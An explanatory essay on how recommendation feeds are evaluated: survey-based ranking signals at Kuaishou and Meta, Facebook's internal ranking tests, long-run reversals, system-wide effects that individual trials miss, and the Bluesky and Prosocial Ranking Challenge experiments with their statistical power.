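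A video feed has no outcome as clear as getting a job. Its designers usually justify it by saying that it gives people what they prefer. *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) disputes that justification, which assumes that satisfying people's preferences is what makes them better off. A platform can avoid settling whether that assumption is right by reporting several measures, as long as it chooses them before seeing the results so that it can't pick whichever one improved.

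### When the test repeats the training

A system trained on a survey should do better on that survey. Li and colleagues at Kuaishou trained their ranking model on satisfaction surveys and counted a rise in satisfied answers as evidence of success. Their offline test was also circular, because it checked the model's ranking against pairs of videos from the same questionnaire. Offline tests of language-model recommenders are partly circular too, since the models are trained on some of people's past choices and tested on others. The Kuaishou results show that the training worked, which was far from certain with so few answers, but they are weaker evidence that users were better off.

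Suppose people's survey answers depend equally on how much a video was worth to them and on how respectable it looks, and that these two qualities are unrelated. If a feed selects videos by their predicted answers, each one-point gain in survey score will consist of about half a point of worth and half a point of respectability. A second survey unaffected by respectability would show only the half-point gain in worth. Collecting more answers to the first survey would not reveal this difference.

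Kuaishou's seven-day retention is a less circular check, and it rose by about 0.04% in both parts of the app. Satisfied answers also rose, but the two figures have different bases, so their sizes are not directly comparable. Meta's test of its question about returning was less circular too, because Bakhshi and colleagues judged the new ranking by sessions and complaints instead of by the survey.

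Answers to different survey questions may be only partly correlated, even when each question is sensible. In Meta's data, answers about returning had a correlation of 0.63 with answers about "worth your time" and 0.58 with answers about matching interests. A feed that raised one of these scores would probably raise the others by less.

### What Facebook's tests found

The most informative tests train a system on one kind of feedback and measure another. In 2022, Facebook trained a model to predict dislike from light negative feedback, such as pressing the X in the corner of a post, and used its predictions in ranking. The table gives the results of this and three other changes, which Cunningham and colleagues collected largely from leaked internal documents.

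| Change | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking partly by predicted dislike | 2022 | "Worth your time" +3.3%, "helps to understand political issues" +3.9%, "leads to useful political discussions" +4.3%, viral inflammatory content −8% to −10% |
| Ranking political posts partly by predicted "worth your time" answers | 2020, over 15 days | Views of misinformation −12% |
| Ranking by "meaningful social interactions" | 2018 | People reporting the highest satisfaction +0.5%, no difference in well-being compared with a six-month holdout group |
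| Hiding like counts on Instagram | Reported in 2021 | Negative social comparison −2%, no effect on well-being |

The first two rows are good evidence that richer feedback can help. Using dismiss-button presses to predict dislikes improved survey answers, even though the dislike model had not learned from those answers. Using predicted survey answers reduced misinformation, which the survey hadn't asked about. Both tests concern a version of Facebook that is several years old, and the published summaries give no margins of error, so the direction of the effects matters more than their exact sizes.

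In the last two rows, the effects shrink as the question gets broader. Participants in the workshop had seen the same pattern on other platforms. One platform said it could reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers but found it very hard to raise general well-being. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that ranking changes usually move broad measures such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. That is less than one point on a 100-point well-being scale where people typically differ from the average by 20 points.

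Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations 80% of the time takes about 12,500 people, split into two equal groups. Facebook's 2018 well-being survey had 100,000 respondents. If its two groups were about equal, it would usually have detected an effect as small as 0.02 standard deviations, so the change probably did very little to the well-being of the average user who answered. Overall satisfaction with Facebook was also hard to change. An internal document described such measures as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

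Because averages can hide large effects on a few people, some changes target those people directly. The workshop paper cites a change to YouTube's recommender that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users most exposed to it. Richer feedback might help most in such cases, because someone with an eating disorder can say that diet videos are a problem for them, even though the same videos are harmless to most viewers.

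### Results that reversed

Facebook once ranked posts for a random group of users without some of its quality measures, such as the penalties for clickbait and ad-heavy pages. After a month, these users were more active than others on most metrics and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than others.

For example, suppose removing the penalties makes the people who stay 0.4% more active but drives away an extra 0.05% of users each month. Total activity would be up 0.35% after one month, back to its starting level after eight, and down 0.8% after two years.

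YouTube saw the opposite reversal when it lowered the ranking of videos that it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. A 2017 book quotes these figures from Cristos Goodrow, the YouTube executive who described the company's satisfaction surveys. They are a company's account of its own success, but they fit the Facebook result.

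A typical launch test of one or two weeks would probably have led Facebook to drop its penalties and YouTube to keep promoting tabloid videos.

Both examples concern quality measures rather than user feedback, but YouTube saw a similar pattern after it added watch time in 2012. Views fell at first, and retention later rose. A survey signal could also have delayed effects, good or bad, and the tests at Kuaishou and Meta were too short to rule them out.

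Longer tests also give a better estimate of how large an effect is. When Facebook gave some users a partly chronological feed in 2018, their time on the service was down by 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. In a 2020 experiment, the average drop over three months was 20%. The feeds in the two tests may have differed, so the length of the test may not explain the whole gap.

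Few researchers outside companies can follow people for long enough to see such changes. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025), which describes POPROX, a research platform for news, found little or no published work on how users' experience of a recommender develops or how long a change takes to have an effect. POPROX was built partly to fill this gap, but very few people have answered its weekly surveys.

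### Why a null result for individuals leaves society open

Experiments on feeds usually compare two groups of people who live in the same society and read the same publishers, so the comparison cannot measure any effect that reaches both groups equally.

Suppose half of a local newspaper's headlines are angry because angry headlines rank well on a platform, and the ranking raises their share of the headlines people see to 60%. The platform then gives 1% of readers a feed that ranks headlines without regard to anger, and angry headlines fall to 50% of what those readers see. The newspaper keeps writing the same headlines because nearly all its readers still have the old feed. If the platform gave everyone the new feed, the newspaper might cut its angry headlines to 20%, and they would then make up 20% of what readers see. The test would have detected 10 points of a 40-point drop.

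Cunningham and colleagues report that publishers told platforms that ranking affects them in ways that tests on individuals miss. The European parties that complained to Facebook described such a change in their own posts. The effect that these tests miss may not be an improvement, because publishers could respond to a new ranking by finding something else to exploit, such as questions that are easy to call "worth your time".

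*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates system-wide effects by calculating how a debate would change if everyone had a chronological feed. In the model, the debate became less segregated because people spread their attention more evenly over the prominent accounts they already retweeted. In the experiment on X, Gauthier and colleagues found that switching individuals to the chronological feed had no significant effect on their hostility toward the other party. The results are compatible, since people can pay attention to a wider range of accounts without liking their opponents any better. But because the first result is calculated from a model, it shows only that a test on individuals could miss a system-wide effect, not that one did.

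### Improving a feed without asking its users

A platform can also use quality measures to reduce harmful content without collecting new feedback. Two experiments tested this during the 2024 US presidential election, with different findings about what users thought of the result.

Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an eight-week experiment, led by William Brady and published in *Nature*, with 2,000 American Bluesky users. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three feeds. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and the third ranked toxic posts and very frequent posters lower and favored constructive dialogue.

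The engagement feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. People who used it came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. They did not post, like or share significantly more or less than other participants. The third feed showed people less toxic content than the engagement feed, and after the election, its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more.

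The larger experiment gave a less comfortable result. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit over about six months. They compared the platforms' own ranking with five alternatives:

1. One raised posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
2. One did the same and also lowered insults and moral outrage.
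3. One replaced political posts with others that challenge stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
4. One replaced them with posts that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value.
5. One added news on topics that suited the person, from 95 credible sources of varied political leanings.

None of them learned from participants' answers about what they wanted. The table gives the average effect of all five.

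| Measure | Effect compared with the platforms' ranking |
|---|---|
| Index of hostility between parties | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Gap in warmth toward one's own party and the other | −1.5 points on a 100-point scale |
| Index of experiences on the platforms | −0.038 standard deviations (worse) |
| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Active time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
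| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Well-being | No significant effect |

The new feeds made people slightly less hostile to their opponents but also slightly lowered their scores on an index of experiences, which combined questions about meaningful connections, useful learning, negative experiences and content that is bad for the world. The added news had the largest effect on both, at −0.044 for hostility and −0.068 for experiences. The second ranking did almost as well on hostility, at −0.042, without a significant loss on experiences, so it looks like the better compromise.

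An effect of 0.027 is so small that a simple comparison of two equal groups would need about 43,000 people to detect it reliably. Stray and colleagues could use fewer because they compared each person's answers with that person's earlier ones, which removes much of the variation between people. They had registered ten main outcomes in advance. If none of the effects were real and the outcomes were independent, at least one would still be statistically significant at the usual 5% level about 40% of the time. Three were significant in this study, and all five rankings moved hostility in the same direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though the estimate for hostility alone is less certain.

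Only 3,739 of the 17,095 people who installed the extension answered the final survey. The researchers found no sign that dropout differed between the groups, so the comparison is probably fair. But people who keep a research extension for months may not resemble other users. The extension also left mobile apps unchanged, which would have weakened the effects.

The two experiments' results on users' experiences may differ because the teams used different baselines. Brady's team compared its redesign with an engagement feed it had built itself. Stray's team had to improve on feeds that large companies had tuned for years using many signals. It is easier to please people by improving on a simple engagement feed.

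Stray and colleagues think the scores may have been lower because the new posts displaced ones that people valued, since much of the added material came from accounts they did not follow. Survey answers or "see less" presses could show which of the added posts people disliked. But Milli and colleagues found that ranking by stated preferences alone removed mainly tweets by the reader's political opponents. A feed could use quality measures to decide what to add and users' answers to choose among the candidates, though neither experiment tested that combination.

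### Trials that vary the feedback itself

To test directly whether richer feedback helps, researchers can randomly assign people to systems that learn from different signals, then compare the systems on a measure none of them learned from. Few published trials from 2025 and 2026 do this. Kuaishou and Meta have each compared feeds with and without a survey signal. Kuaishou has also compared two rewards for its generative recommender, and Meta has varied the weight given to heart reactions for its chatbot. None of these trials added several kinds of feedback one at a time or reported an effect on well-being.

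Research on user controls mostly examines whether people can use them. *PILOT* (2025) describes two studies of a system that lets people on Bluesky shape their feeds. Participants used quick reactions to steer while browsing, and explicit rules or written requests to set out their preferences deliberately. More expressive controls alone did not make the system usable, because participants also had to understand what it had recorded about them and be able to check the effects. The studies show how a platform could collect better requests, but not how much following those requests would improve a feed.

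An older experiment comes closer to the right design. In *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?*, Zhao, Harper and colleagues compared six recommendation algorithms by testing them on 1,508 people who took part for at least a month. They recorded participants' behavior and their opinions of the system.

A modern version could have four groups, whose feeds learn from behavior alone, behavior and survey answers, behavior and controls, or all three. Comparing the last group with the others would show whether surveys and controls add to each other or mostly provide the same information. To detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between any two groups, the trial would need about 6,300 people in each group to give final answers, or about 25,000 in total. If people dropped out at the rate they did in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, it would have to start with about 115,000. A large platform could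 recruit that many in a day, but few universities could.

### How far to trust the published tests

Employees of the companies that run the feeds wrote most of the reports on survey signals. They have data that outsiders can't get, and their random assignment is usually sound. But a company gains little from reporting that a survey model failed, so an unknown number of failures may be unpublished.

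This selection also exaggerates the successes. In Meta's test of its question about returning, a rise in sessions had to exceed about 0.026% to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.01%, any significant rise would be at least 2.6 times the true size. Companies could remove much of the doubt by registering their tests in advance and reporting all of them.

Independent researchers face a different problem, because the company that controls a feed can change it while they are studying it. In the 2020 experiment that academics ran with Meta, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources on Facebook was 70% higher in the chronological feed than in the usual one. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* objects that Facebook had made temporary emergency changes to its ranking after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The usual feed therefore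 showed less misinformation than normal for part of the experiment, so the comparison is weaker evidence about Facebook's ranking in an ordinary month.

Small effects can matter when a platform has many users. Suppose 5% of a platform's 100 million users score low enough on a well-being questionnaire to concern a doctor. If everyone's score fell by 0.05 standard deviations, that share would rise to about 5.5%, or roughly 540,000 more people. A test with 3,000 respondents would miss a change of this size about 70% of the time.

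Platforms can measure commercial gains much more precisely than gains in well-being, because they record every user's behavior but can learn about well-being only from those who answer a survey. A 0.03% rise in sessions, like the one in Meta's test, is too small for any user to notice, but on a platform that 400 million people open once a day, it amounts to 120,000 extra visits daily, and the company can detect it within two weeks.
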